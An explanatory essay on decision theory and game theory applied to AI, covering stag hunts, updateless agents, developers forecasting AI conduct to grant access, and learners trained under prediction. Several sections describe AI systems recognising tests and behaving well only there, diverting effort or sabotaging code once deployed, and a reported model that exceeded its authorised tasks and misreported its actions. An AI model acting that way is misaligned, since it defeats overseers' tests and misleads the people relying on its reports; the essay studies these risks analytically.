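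The same dispute came up in comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, this time about Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One commenter suggested that a UDT agent should swerve for a driver who is mad, but crash into one who became mad in order to exploit it, because someone clever enough to try this would foresee the crash and stay sane. Another commenter asked how a human should play against the first commenter's formal version of UDT if the program could simulate her. The first commenter eventually conceded that the human would drive straight on and the program would swerve.

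### What an updateless player could do instead

Defenders of UDT want the agent to choose a policy before it considers its situation. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher who can predict the agent threatens to release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, an agent following CDT pays. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat, so refusing is the better policy.

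In the number game, the corresponding policy is to write 5 whatever the simulation shows. A human who foresees this gets 5 by writing 5 and nothing by writing 9. But the simulator gets nothing from anyone who writes 9 anyway. If a fraction f of its opponents foresee the policy and write 5, and the rest write 9, the simulator averages 5f. An agent known to accept any demand would get 1 from everybody, so always writing 5 is better if f is more than 1/5.

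A softer policy costs less. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a proposal to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones with a probability that increases with how unfair they are. For instance, the simulator could give in to a demand for 9 with a probability of 55%. An opponent who demands 9 would then average $4.95, slightly less than by writing 5. The simulator would average 55 cents against opponents who write 9 regardless, and the policy would be worthwhile if about one opponent in ten responded to it by writing 5.

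It is difficult to state a general theory that produces such a policy. UDT sets aside the agent's observations, but not the results of its calculations. The agent calculates what the human will write by simulating her, so it then treats her 9 as fixed and writes 1. According to Dai, the human's reasoning exploits this. The obvious remedy is to make the agent updateless about logical facts too, but he says nobody knows how to do so without creating other problems.

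The agent could instead write 5 without simulating the human, and a human who understood this would have no reason to ask for 9. When a reader suggested something similar for a related puzzle, cousin_it replied that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of when to stop thinking. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a later version, UDT 2, in which the agent decides how long to think before it settles on a policy. But an agent that stops early has to rely on its early beliefs about what further calculation would show, and the best available theory of such beliefs guarantees almost nothing about their quality.

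### When both players are updateless

Suppose these problems have a solution and both players adopt it. If the players are exact copies in identical situations, they will write the same number in the number game, and the best number for both to write is 5. Copies thus avoid the waste that other pairs risk, for much the same reason that they can hunt stag.

Players who aren't copies have a problem that UDT doesn't solve. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that an updateless agent always benefits from being able to fix its policy before the other player does. If both try to go first, each has to decide without knowing what the other has decided, in what the post calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents also have less time to think, even though a policy is harder to choose than a single action.

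*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes a similar objection. Two agents who avoid taking account of each other's demands are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Suppose one of them thinks the other has committed to writing either 1 or 5. It does better by committing to 9 if it thinks the chance of a 1 is above 5/9, the tipping credence from the human's problem. If both agents think this, both write 9 and get nothing. Neither has violated UDT, because UDT doesn't specify what they should initially believe about each other.

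Two agents can both accept UDT and still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice and how they approximate the ideal calculation. A defender therefore can't assume that agents with the same decision theory will make the same fair demand, though agents running the same procedure would. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents for whom cooperating is evidence that others like them will cooperate. These agents have different values, so they still need a way to choose a compromise, and the paper models their situation as a bargaining problem.

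The stag hunt doesn't have this difficulty if the players can read each other's programs. Each can commit to hunting stag if the other has made the same commitment, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that agents who follow CDT can do this too. This works because both hunters want the same outcome. In the number game, each player could commit to accepting 5 if the other does, but could also commit to accepting nothing less than 9.

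*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* also considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for players who disagree about what is fair. Each player starts with the outcome it considers fair, then makes concessions until their offers meet. Each concession leaves both players slightly worse off than the one before. Neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, and the result is usually still much better than conflict. But a player who expects the other to back down may refuse to take part, because joining would make conflict less bad for the other player, who might then demand more. The other player could promise not to demand more, but would have to prove what it would have demanded if the first player had stayed out.

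## An AI system whose access depends on a forecast of its conduct

A company that decides how much to let an AI system do also has a stake in forecasting correctly, since it can lose by trusting a system that won't cooperate or by restricting one that would. Suppose a developer has a long software project that the system can finish only with wide access to servers, tools and data. The system can cooperate fully, putting all its effort into the project, or divert some effort to its own ends. The developer grants wide access if it forecasts full cooperation, and narrow access otherwise.

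The payoffs below measure how well each outcome serves the ends that the system's behaviour is directed towards. This does not presuppose that the system is conscious or has real desires. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that this sort of analysis only requires the system to behave as if it reasoned strategically.

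### When access is a stag hunt

| | Forecast: full cooperation (wide access) | Forecast: diversion (narrow access) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate fully** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **Divert effort** | c = 3 | d = 3 |

Full cooperation corresponds to hunting the stag. If access is narrow, the project fails and a system that cooperated fully gets nothing. Diverting effort yields 3 under either forecast.

This is a stag hunt because a is greater than c. Once the system has wide access, it gets 4 from honouring the developer's trust and 3 from exploiting it, so it has no reason to abuse the access. If the forecast is based on records of past conduct, the system's current choice cannot influence the forecast, and the full analysis of the original stag hunt applies.

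But wide access may also make diversion more rewarding, since a system with more servers has more to divert. Suppose that c rises to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Diversion then has the higher payoff under each forecast (5 against 4, and 3 against 0), although the system still gets more from full cooperation under wide access than from diversion under restrictions (4 against 3). These payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Diversion is the only ratifiable option however accurate the forecast is, so neither selection rule is needed. EDT recommends full cooperation when 4p > 3p + 5(1 − p), or p > 5/6.

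The developer may be able to change which of these problems the system faces. Suppose it monitors systems with wide access, and any system caught diverting effort gets nothing. If monitoring succeeds with probability m, exploiting trust is worth 5(1 − m), which is below 4 once m is above 1/5. Monitoring that catches a quarter of abuses would therefore turn the Newcomb version into a stag hunt. It would not guarantee cooperation, because a system that expects narrow access still does better by diverting effort.

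### What the developer stands to lose

The predictor in the original stag hunt got 1 for any correct forecast. A developer's two possible mistakes are unlikely to cost the same. Suppose that misplaced trust costs it 9 and needless restriction costs it 1. With the payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, the products of the losses are:

- leaving stag: 1 × 1 = 1
- leaving hare: 3 × 9 = 27

Hare was already risk-dominant by 3 to 1, and the developer's stakes make the gap nine times as wide. Full cooperation would be risk-dominant only if a exceeded 30.

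The developer's losses don't affect the risk-dominance rule, which adds up only the system's payoffs. If a were 7, the rule would select full cooperation (7 against 6), even though hare would still be risk-dominant in the game (27 against 4). The developer's losses still matter to the system because they determine how confident the developer has to be before it grants wide access.

With stakes of 9 and 1, the developer should grant access only if the probability of full cooperation is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Suppose that half of all systems cooperate fully and that the developer correctly assesses 80% of each kind. A favourable assessment then raises the probability of cooperation from 50% to 80%. That is still below 90%, so the developer restricts every system, and one that cooperates gets 0 for certain. Against a disinterested predictor with the same accuracy, both options would be ratifiable.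 Here only diversion is, and the arguments from higher payoff and from lower risk both fail. If the developer correctly assessed 95% of each kind, it would grant access to systems assessed favourably, and a cooperating system would have an expected payoff of 3.8.

### When the choice may cause the forecast

Developers often forecast conduct by testing. Suppose the developer runs one instance of the system in a simulated deployment and uses its behavior to decide how much access to give a second, deployed instance. Neither instance can tell which one it is. The tested instance's choice causes the forecast, which was impossible in all the earlier stag hunts.

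*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses the same possibility in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or a simulation the predictor is running. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts a million dollars in the real agent's opaque box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth $499,500 more on average than taking both, so CDT recommends it.

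In the access game, let s be the system's credence that the other instance cooperates fully. If the system is the deployed instance, s is also its credence that the developer forecast cooperation. If it is the tested instance, its choice determines the access, and the deployed instance then cooperates with probability s.

| | If deployed | If tested | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate fully** | 4s | 4s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + s | (3 + 5s)/2 |
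| **Divert effort** | 3 | 0s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 3s | (6 − 3s)/2 |

Cooperation has the higher average when 8s is more than 3. The causal threshold for stag therefore falls from 3/4 to 3/8.

A different calculation gives the same figure. Suppose each instance cooperates with probability s, independently of the other. The deployed instance averages 4s² + 3(1 − s), which is 3 when s is 0, falls to about 2.44 when s is 3/8, and rises to 4 when s is 1. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study problems in which an agent cannot remember whether it has been in the same situation before. They define a CDT equilibrium as a strategy the agent cannot improve on by deviating once, if it expects to follow the strategy everywhere else. The access game has three such equilibria: always cooperating, always diverting, and cooperating with probability 3/8, where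 the agent is indifferent and the average payoff is lowest.

So diversion is still ratifiable. A system that is sure it will divert effort gains nothing by cooperating if it is in the test, because the deployed instance won't use the wide access for the project, and loses 3 by cooperating if it is the deployed instance. But the range of starting credences that leads to each option has changed. An agent who starts evenly undecided ends up choosing hare in the original stag hunt and full cooperation here.

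In the Newcomb version, when c is 5, the tested instance has a reason to earn wide access whatever the deployed instance will do with it. If the system is equally likely to be either instance, full cooperation is better when s is above 1/4. Uncertainty about which instance it is therefore makes both options ratifiable, where only one was before, and turns the game into a coordination problem.

#### What the lower threshold assumes

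The tested instance has to care about what happens in deployment. If it cared only about its own session, it would have no reason to earn access for another instance. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explicitly assumes that simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world.

The calculation also uses one credence for both the forecast and the deployed instance's choice. This is reasonable if the instances reason alike, but in general the condition is that the two credences add up to more than 3/4. A system that was sure the developer had forecast diversion would therefore need to be more than 75% confident that the deployed instance will cooperate.

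The threshold also depends on the system's credence, t, that it is the tested instance. It equals 3/4 × (1 − t), so a 10% chance of being tested lowers it only to 67.5%. Adding tests raises t, but whether this favours cooperation depends on how the instances vary. Suppose the system must pass all nine tests to get wide access. If all ten instances are certain to act alike, the threshold falls to 7.5%. If each one cooperates with probability s independently of the others, the threshold is about 75%, because another instance has probably failed, in which case cooperating achieves nothing.

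The chance of being tested can itself be unclear. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a simulation, and otherwise forecasts at random. In the access game, such a predictor would create one instance of the system if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. One view spreads credence evenly over the three possible instances, which makes the chance of being tested 1/3. Another keeps a credence of 1/2 in each side of the coin, which makes it 1/4. The threshold for cooperation is 1/2 on the first view and 5/8 on the second. When the predictor runs exact copies of the agent, earlier results that Cooper and colleagues build on show that the first view always allows a causal agent to follow the policy with the best average payoff. It may also allow worse policies, as certain diversion shows.

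Finally, there has to be a tested instance that the system might itself be, and a developer who forecasts its conduct by reading old records does not create one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that is sure to match its choice, even if nobody ran a simulation. This is much harder to accept than the idea that the agent might be either of two running programs.

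### When the developer must pay to test

So far the developer has always tested, but tests cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what another will do and then choose the best reply. Its main example is close to the Newcomb version of the access game. Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant made by the company Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank.

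If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, there is still an equilibrium in which she expects defection and doesn't simulate it. In another, the company makes the assistant defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. At a lower price, the company would defect less often, but Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

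Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies to games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a strategy. In these games, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. A stag hunt doesn't meet the condition, because both players hunting stag is already an equilibrium. The players lack a reason to expect that equilibrium rather than the other one.

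Simulation provides such a reason only if the developer is paid to run it. A subsidised developer always tests, so the system's policy determines its access, and the system does best by cooperating (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If testing is free or has a price, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains. A developer who is sure that the system will divert effort restricts it without testing, and a system that expects this diverts effort. With stakes of 9 and 1, a perfect test is worth at most 0.9 to the developer, when it thinks full cooperation is 90% likely, and nothing when it is certain either way. The developer therefore has no incentive to test in the equilibrium that testing would show to be wasteful. A legal duty to test could have the same effect as a subsidy if the system knew about it.

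Simulation does harm in other games. In an example from the 2023 paper, two partners run a successful business and one of them protects a share of the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, the first partner would foresee the theft and refuse to start the business, leaving both worse off. Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In the battle of the sexes, subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium that the simulator prefers. The better predictor had the same disadvantage in the number game.

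#### Learning only the probabilities

A developer may be unable to foresee a system's exact choice if the system randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probability of each choice. This weaker simulation no longer helps in a simple trust game. Suppose cooperation gives each side 20, while the simulator loses 100 if the other side defects. The other side can submit a program that cooperates just over five times in six, which makes trust barely worthwhile for the simulator. Her gain is then smaller than the payoff she gives up to simulate, so she stops simulating and trust breaks down.

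A middle option can restore it. If the simulator can also trust partially, for a gain of 10 or a loss of 25, she prefers this to full trust whenever the program cooperates less than about 88% of the time. To get full trust, the program must therefore cooperate more often than that, which leaves her with a gain. The general result holds only if the simulated side gains enough when full trust is honoured. It gives developers a reason to have levels of access between wide and narrow, besides limiting the damage.

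The same paper shows that in coordination games where players who fail to match get nothing, such as the Nice Demon, simulation that takes few resources keeps all the original equilibria and adds new ones. The new equilibria are better for both players than the one in which they randomise over all their options, but worse for the simulator than matching on her favourite. Simulation can help more when the players have to trust each other as well as coordinate, for instance when they must agree on one of several joint projects and each project gives one of them an opportunity to cheat. If they disagree about which project is best, and a breakdown of trust is bad enough for the simulated player, simulation can add an equilibrium that is better for both than any in the original game.

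### Tests that the system recognises

All these results depend on a simulated agent being unable to tell that it is simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* shows how easily the set-up itself can reveal whether an agent is simulated. Two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real. Only the real agents see a simulation first, so they know that they are real, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome. They can sustain cooperation if the simulated agents also watch simulations, in a chain that has a small chance of stopping at each step. In the access game, a test that never offers wide access has a similar flaw, since any instance with wide access can infer that it is deployed.

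A system's ability to recognise tests does no harm when a is above c. The system cooperates in the test to earn wide access, and the deployed instance, seeing that it has wide access, cooperates because 4 is more than 3. When c is above a, the system also cooperates in the test, but the deployed instance exploits its access. Both kinds of system pass the test, so the developer can't tell from the result which kind it has. If fewer than 90% of systems are the kind that cooperates when deployed with wide access, the developer should restrict them all. The cooperative systems then lose the stag payoff because the others would have exploited wide access.

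Kovařík and colleagues analyze a similar case with larger numbers in their 2025 paper. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it sees no sabotage, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once deployed.

- **Fixed conduct:** A misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of all tasks, tests included. One that passes every test then has less than one chance in 20,000 of being misaligned.
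- **Full recognition:** The assistant always knows whether it is in a test. A misaligned one behaves well throughout the tests and sabotages its work afterwards, so passing shows nothing.
- **No recognition:** The assistant must use a single rate of sabotage for tests and real work. If honest work is worth nothing to it, its best rate is about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it does pass, sabotages about ten tasks.

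The last result depends heavily on honest work being worth nothing. By the paper's formula, the assistant's best rate of sabotage falls to zero once an honest task is worth more than 1/1,001 of a sabotaged one. Even if a system would gain hundreds of times more from exploiting trust than from honouring it, it will still honour it if it can't tell tests from real work and would lose everything by failing just one of 1,000 tests. The authors warn against relying on such results in practice, because a real system may be able to do harm that the tests don't detect.

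Partial recognition can be as bad as full recognition. In a model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen that the 2025 paper describes, an assistant sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in a test or only in deployment. If deployment usually contains such clues, their absence suggests a test, so a misaligned assistant can behave well until it sees a deployment clue, and more tests make no difference. If tests usually contain clues, their absence suggests deployment, so the assistant may misbehave when it sees none, and more tests can catch it. Developers who want informative tests therefore need to remove clues that reveal deployment as well as clues that reveal a test.

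#### How much accuracy is lost

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* treats this as an information leak, in which a system can infer its situation from the way a developer runs a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models classified transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal activity of each of six models, with scores above 0.7. Models' statements about being in a test are a less useful guide, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning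 it.

These scores measure how well a system can recognise a test, but a forecast loses accuracy only if the system acts on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. However, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, which shows that a model can do both. They could also make it behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity.

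Even a small amount of this behaviour would matter in the access game. Suppose that half of all systems would divert effort, and that a fraction w of these recognise the test and cooperate in it. Systems that would cooperate anyway always pass. A system that passes will then cooperate with probability 1/(1 + w), which is above 0.9 only if w is below 1/9. If w is 40%, a system that passes has only a 71% chance of cooperating, and the developer should keep access narrow. None of the published scores measures how often a system would both recognise a test and exploit the developer's trust afterwards, so none gives a value for w.

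An evaluator may decide that it can't make a forecast. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*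 adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further training.

OpenAI based this decision about access on a forecast that the model would behave much as it had in tests if millions of people used it in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. But the decision may not have been part of a game. Nothing in these reports suggests that the model anticipated how OpenAI would respond to the tests, or that it went beyond its instructions for strategic reasons. If the model's conduct didn't depend on what it expected OpenAI to forecast, OpenAI was the only player and had to consider both how likely bad conduct was and how much harm it would do. With the illustrative stakes of 9 and 1, a probability of bad conduct above 10% would be enough to withhold wide access, so a model that behaved well most of the time could still fail to qualify.

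OpenAI also had to give up some benefit by pausing the release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less inclined than earlier ones to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes wide access more valuable if the model stays within its instructions and more dangerous if it doesn't, so it can make it worse both to withhold a model that would have complied and to release one that won't.

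Evaluation awareness weakens the case for releasing a model that passes its tests more than the case for withholding one that fails. A system that recognises a test and wants wide access has a reason to hide bad conduct, but no reason to display it. The failures OpenAI saw are therefore fairly good evidence of how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with users, whether or not it could recognise the tests. If it had passed, OpenAI would also have needed to know whether it behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

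## Learning systems trained while their choices are forecast

An AI system acquires most of its habits in training, where it comes to repeat whatever brought high rewards. Unlike an agent deliberating about a single stag hunt, a learner that plays thousands of them sees the payoffs from earlier games. It often still fails to discover that hunting stag yields more, because those payoffs depend on what the predictor already expects it to do.

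### Rewards that depend on the learner's policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on both the option they pick and their policy (the probabilities with which they pick each option). Its practical example is a self-driving car. If the car drives cautiously on random days and other drivers can't tell which, caution looks worthwhile because it prevents accidents and adds little time to trips. Once such cars are common and known to drive cautiously, other drivers cut them off, and cautious trips take much longer.

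The learners in the paper are value-based. Each keeps an estimate of the reward from every option, usually picks the option with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, if the learner's policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor forecasts one box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 if full, and the transparent box is worth 5. Always taking one box yields 10, and always taking both yields 5. But whatever the current policy is, taking both boxes yields 5 more on average than taking one. The learner's estimates reflect this difference, so it learns to take both boxes and gets 5.

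Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which here means that every option the policy uses is the best one available, given that policy. They assume that the learner comes to pick its top-rated option almost always, and that its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. If another option were better, its estimates would eventually reflect that and the learner would move away from the policy.

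A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always picks the city it currently rates higher can't converge to that policy. The paper also constructs a problem with three options where even learners that adjust their probabilities more gradually provably fail to converge.

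Coordination games don't have this difficulty, but the theorem doesn't determine their outcome either. Bell and colleagues give an example with the Nice Demon's payoffs, in which matching on the first option yields 2 and matching on the second yields 1. The opponent draws its choice from the learner's own policy. Three policies are ratifiable: always picking the first option, always picking the second, and picking the first with probability 1/3. Finding out which one a learner reaches requires following the learning process.

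### Trial and error in the stag hunt

Let s be the probability that the learner hunts stag, and suppose that the predictor forecasts stag with the same probability. Hunting stag gets the learner 4 if the predictor forecast stag and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4s, while taking the hare always gets it 3. A learner that treats the forecast as given therefore shifts towards stag only when s is above 3/4, because below that stag has the lower average payoff. For example, a learner that hunts stag one time in ten gets an average of 0.4 when it does so, and more experience only confirms that hare is better.

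Exploration makes stag harder to sustain. Suppose the learner picks its favourite option with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. When stag is the favourite, it yields 4(1 − ε) on average, which is less than hare's 3 if ε is above 1/4. A learner that explores 30% of the time gets 2.8 from stag and switches to hare. If its designers later cut exploration to 5%, stag yields only 0.2, so the learner never switches back. Hare can remain the favourite as long as ε is below 3/4.

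The same thing happens under the softmax rule, which Bell and colleagues also study. The learner chooses each option with a probability that rises with its rating, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the ratings affect the choice. At a temperature of 1, the only stable policy in this stag hunt is to hunt stag about 6% of the time. A policy that mostly hunts stag becomes stable only below a temperature of about 0.28. Designers normally start with a high temperature and lower it slowly, so by the time a mostly-stag policy could be stable, the learner is already hunting hare almost every time.

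Bad luck can also make a learner switch from stag to hare. Suppose a learner explores 10% of the time and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. While it favours stag, stag yields 3.6 on average. If its estimate starts at 3.6, two hare forecasts in a row reduce it to 3.24 and then 2.92, which is below hare's 3. Once the learner favours hare, stag yields 0.4 on average. If the estimate falls to 0.4, raising it above 3 would take 13 stag forecasts in a row on the occasions when the learner tries stag. Shrinking the adjustments over time reduces the effect of luck but doesn't change the 3/4 threshold.

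So risk dominance is a fairly good guide to where noisy learners of this kind end up, although they would earn more by hunting stag.

### Learners that take account of their effect on the forecast

A learner could instead ask how much its whole policy earns. With the same predictor, the average payoff is the same as for the system that might have been a tested copy:

4s² + 3(1 − s)

The slope of this expression is 8s − 3, so a learner that keeps adjusting s to raise its average moves towards stag from any s above 3/8. It helps to split the slope into two parts:

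8s − 3 = (4s − 3) + 4s

A learner's gain from hunting stag slightly more often has two parts: what it would gain if the forecast stayed the same, and what it gains because the predictor forecasts stag slightly more often. A value-based learner responds only to the first part.

| Starting probability of stag | Treats the forecast as given | Counts its effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| below 3/8 | ends with hare | ends with hare |
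| 3/8 to 3/4 | ends with hare | ends with stag |
| above 3/4 | ends with stag | ends with stag |

The two kinds of learner disagree only in the middle row, whereas in Newcomb's problem they disagree from every starting point. Even a learner of the second kind ends with hare if its probability of hunting stag starts below 3/8 and it changes its policy in small steps, since each step towards stag lowers its average payoff. It would have to compare whole policies to discover that always hunting stag yields 4. Earlier work noted by Bell and colleagues usually finds that learners that rate policies directly converge to the policy EDT recommends among those they consider.

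Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities directly and are common in training language models, to later work. Despite the name, the usual versions belong in the middle column of the table, because they make an option more likely when it earns more than average and don't calculate how a change in the policy would alter the reward for each option. Scoring several answers from the same model against one another has the same effect. If a fraction s of the answers are stag, a stag answer scores about 4s and a hare answer scores 3, so training reinforces stag only when s is above 3/4.

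Bell and colleagues mention learning a function that predicts the average reward of any policy as a possible remedy, but they say its practicality remains to be seen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a learner that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment. It averages over some of them as usual, but assumes the worst where it has no basis for assigning probabilities. The paper reports that this learner finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

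Assuming the worst can't produce that result alone, because taking both boxes has the better worst case if the opaque box might be empty whatever the learner does. The learner also needs a hypothesis that connects the forecast to its policy. Similarly, in the stag hunt, a learner that treats the forecast as unknown takes the hare, which guarantees 3. A learner hunts stag if it assumes in all its hypotheses that the predictor copies its policy. The implementation is a proof of concept for single decisions with a few possible outcomes, so it isn't yet evidence about large systems.

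#### Forecasting the act instead of the policy

Ordinary learners do much better if the predictor foresees each individual act, including the random ones. If the predictor is right with probability p, stag yields 4p on average whatever the learner's policy, and hare yields 3. With enough exploration, a value-based learner then comes to choose stag from any starting point when p is above 3/4, as EDT recommends. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* reported in 2016 that standard learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem similarly came to choose whichever act had the higher expected reward.

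Bell and colleagues think that predicting an AI system's policy is more realistic than predicting its individual acts, since a program can randomise its acts while anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities. If so, whether a trained system acts like an evidentialist or a causalist may depend less on its training method than on whether the predictors in its training could foresee its random choices.

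What a learner comes to choose also depends on who assigns its reward. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on expected payoffs, so the agent and the overseer each have a decision theory. Suppose the predictor forecasts 99% of acts correctly but the overseer doesn't know the forecast. An overseer who uses CDT and thinks either forecast equally likely scores stag at 2 and hare at 3. The learner will therefore hunt hare, though rewards based on the actual payoffs would have taught it to hunt stag.

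### What language models say when asked

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about Newcomb's problem, so they can discuss decision theory without having learned it from rewards. In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset, now known as DTBench, to test how well models do this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. The 407 capability questions, such as what a given theory implies in a given case, have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no correct answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions.

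Leading models now answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, which is close to the highest score they think possible. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the 2024 work also found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. It also describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took one box.

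The test was then repeated with $1,001 in place of the million dollars. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box now yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so EDT recommends taking both. One model declined to answer, two switched to both boxes and the other four stayed with one box. DeepSeek and Grok calculated roughly the same averages but drew opposite conclusions from them. With only one or two answers per model, the test can't establish much about any of them, but it suggests that a model's answer to the standard problem doesn't reliably predict how it would weigh payoffs in a less familiar one.

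Attitude questions can also measure something other than attitudes to decision theory. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer when it sees that her code will produce an AI agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could easily think that no warning is required.

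The published descriptions of DTBench mention predictions and near copies but not coordination games. A stag hunt would work poorly as an attitude question, because the scoring requires an answer from each theory, and CDT gives none for a stag hunt without the agent's credence about the forecast. A capability question could supply that credence and ask what CDT implies. A model might answer that question correctly and still choose hare whenever it played, if training had taught it to.

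### Forecasts that shape what they forecast

So far the forecast has followed the learner's act or policy, but a forecast can also change the behavior it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative forecast can also defeat itself, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast there.

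Suppose the predictor in the stag hunt announces its forecast before the agent chooses. If it announces stag, she hunts stag, because her payoff is 4 rather than 3, and if it announces hare, she hunts hare. The announcement therefore determines which equilibrium is reached. Since the forecast is correct either way, a predictor rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer one announcement to the other.

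A predictor's perfect record doesn't show whether it tracks choices or shapes them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes and still issue forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. To find out, someone would have to change or withhold the forecast and see whether the agent chose differently.

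Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively stable forecasts from performatively optimal ones. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces, which makes it the forecaster's counterpart of a ratifiable option. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower expected error when each is scored on the outcomes it would produce. In their main example, the forecast affects a coin's chance of landing heads. That chance might be 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rise by a fifth of a percentage point for each percentage point added to the forecast.

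- **Stable forecast:** A forecast of 75% makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. The expected squared error is 0.1875.
- **Optimal forecast:** A forecast of about 83% makes the chance of heads about 77%. The expected squared error is about 0.1833.

The optimal forecast exaggerates, so it is less honest than the stable one, but its error is smaller because it makes the coin more predictable. A forecaster trained to minimise its error after its forecasts have influenced the outcome can therefore have an incentive to push the agent towards whatever behaviour is easier to predict, even if other behaviour would be better for the agent.

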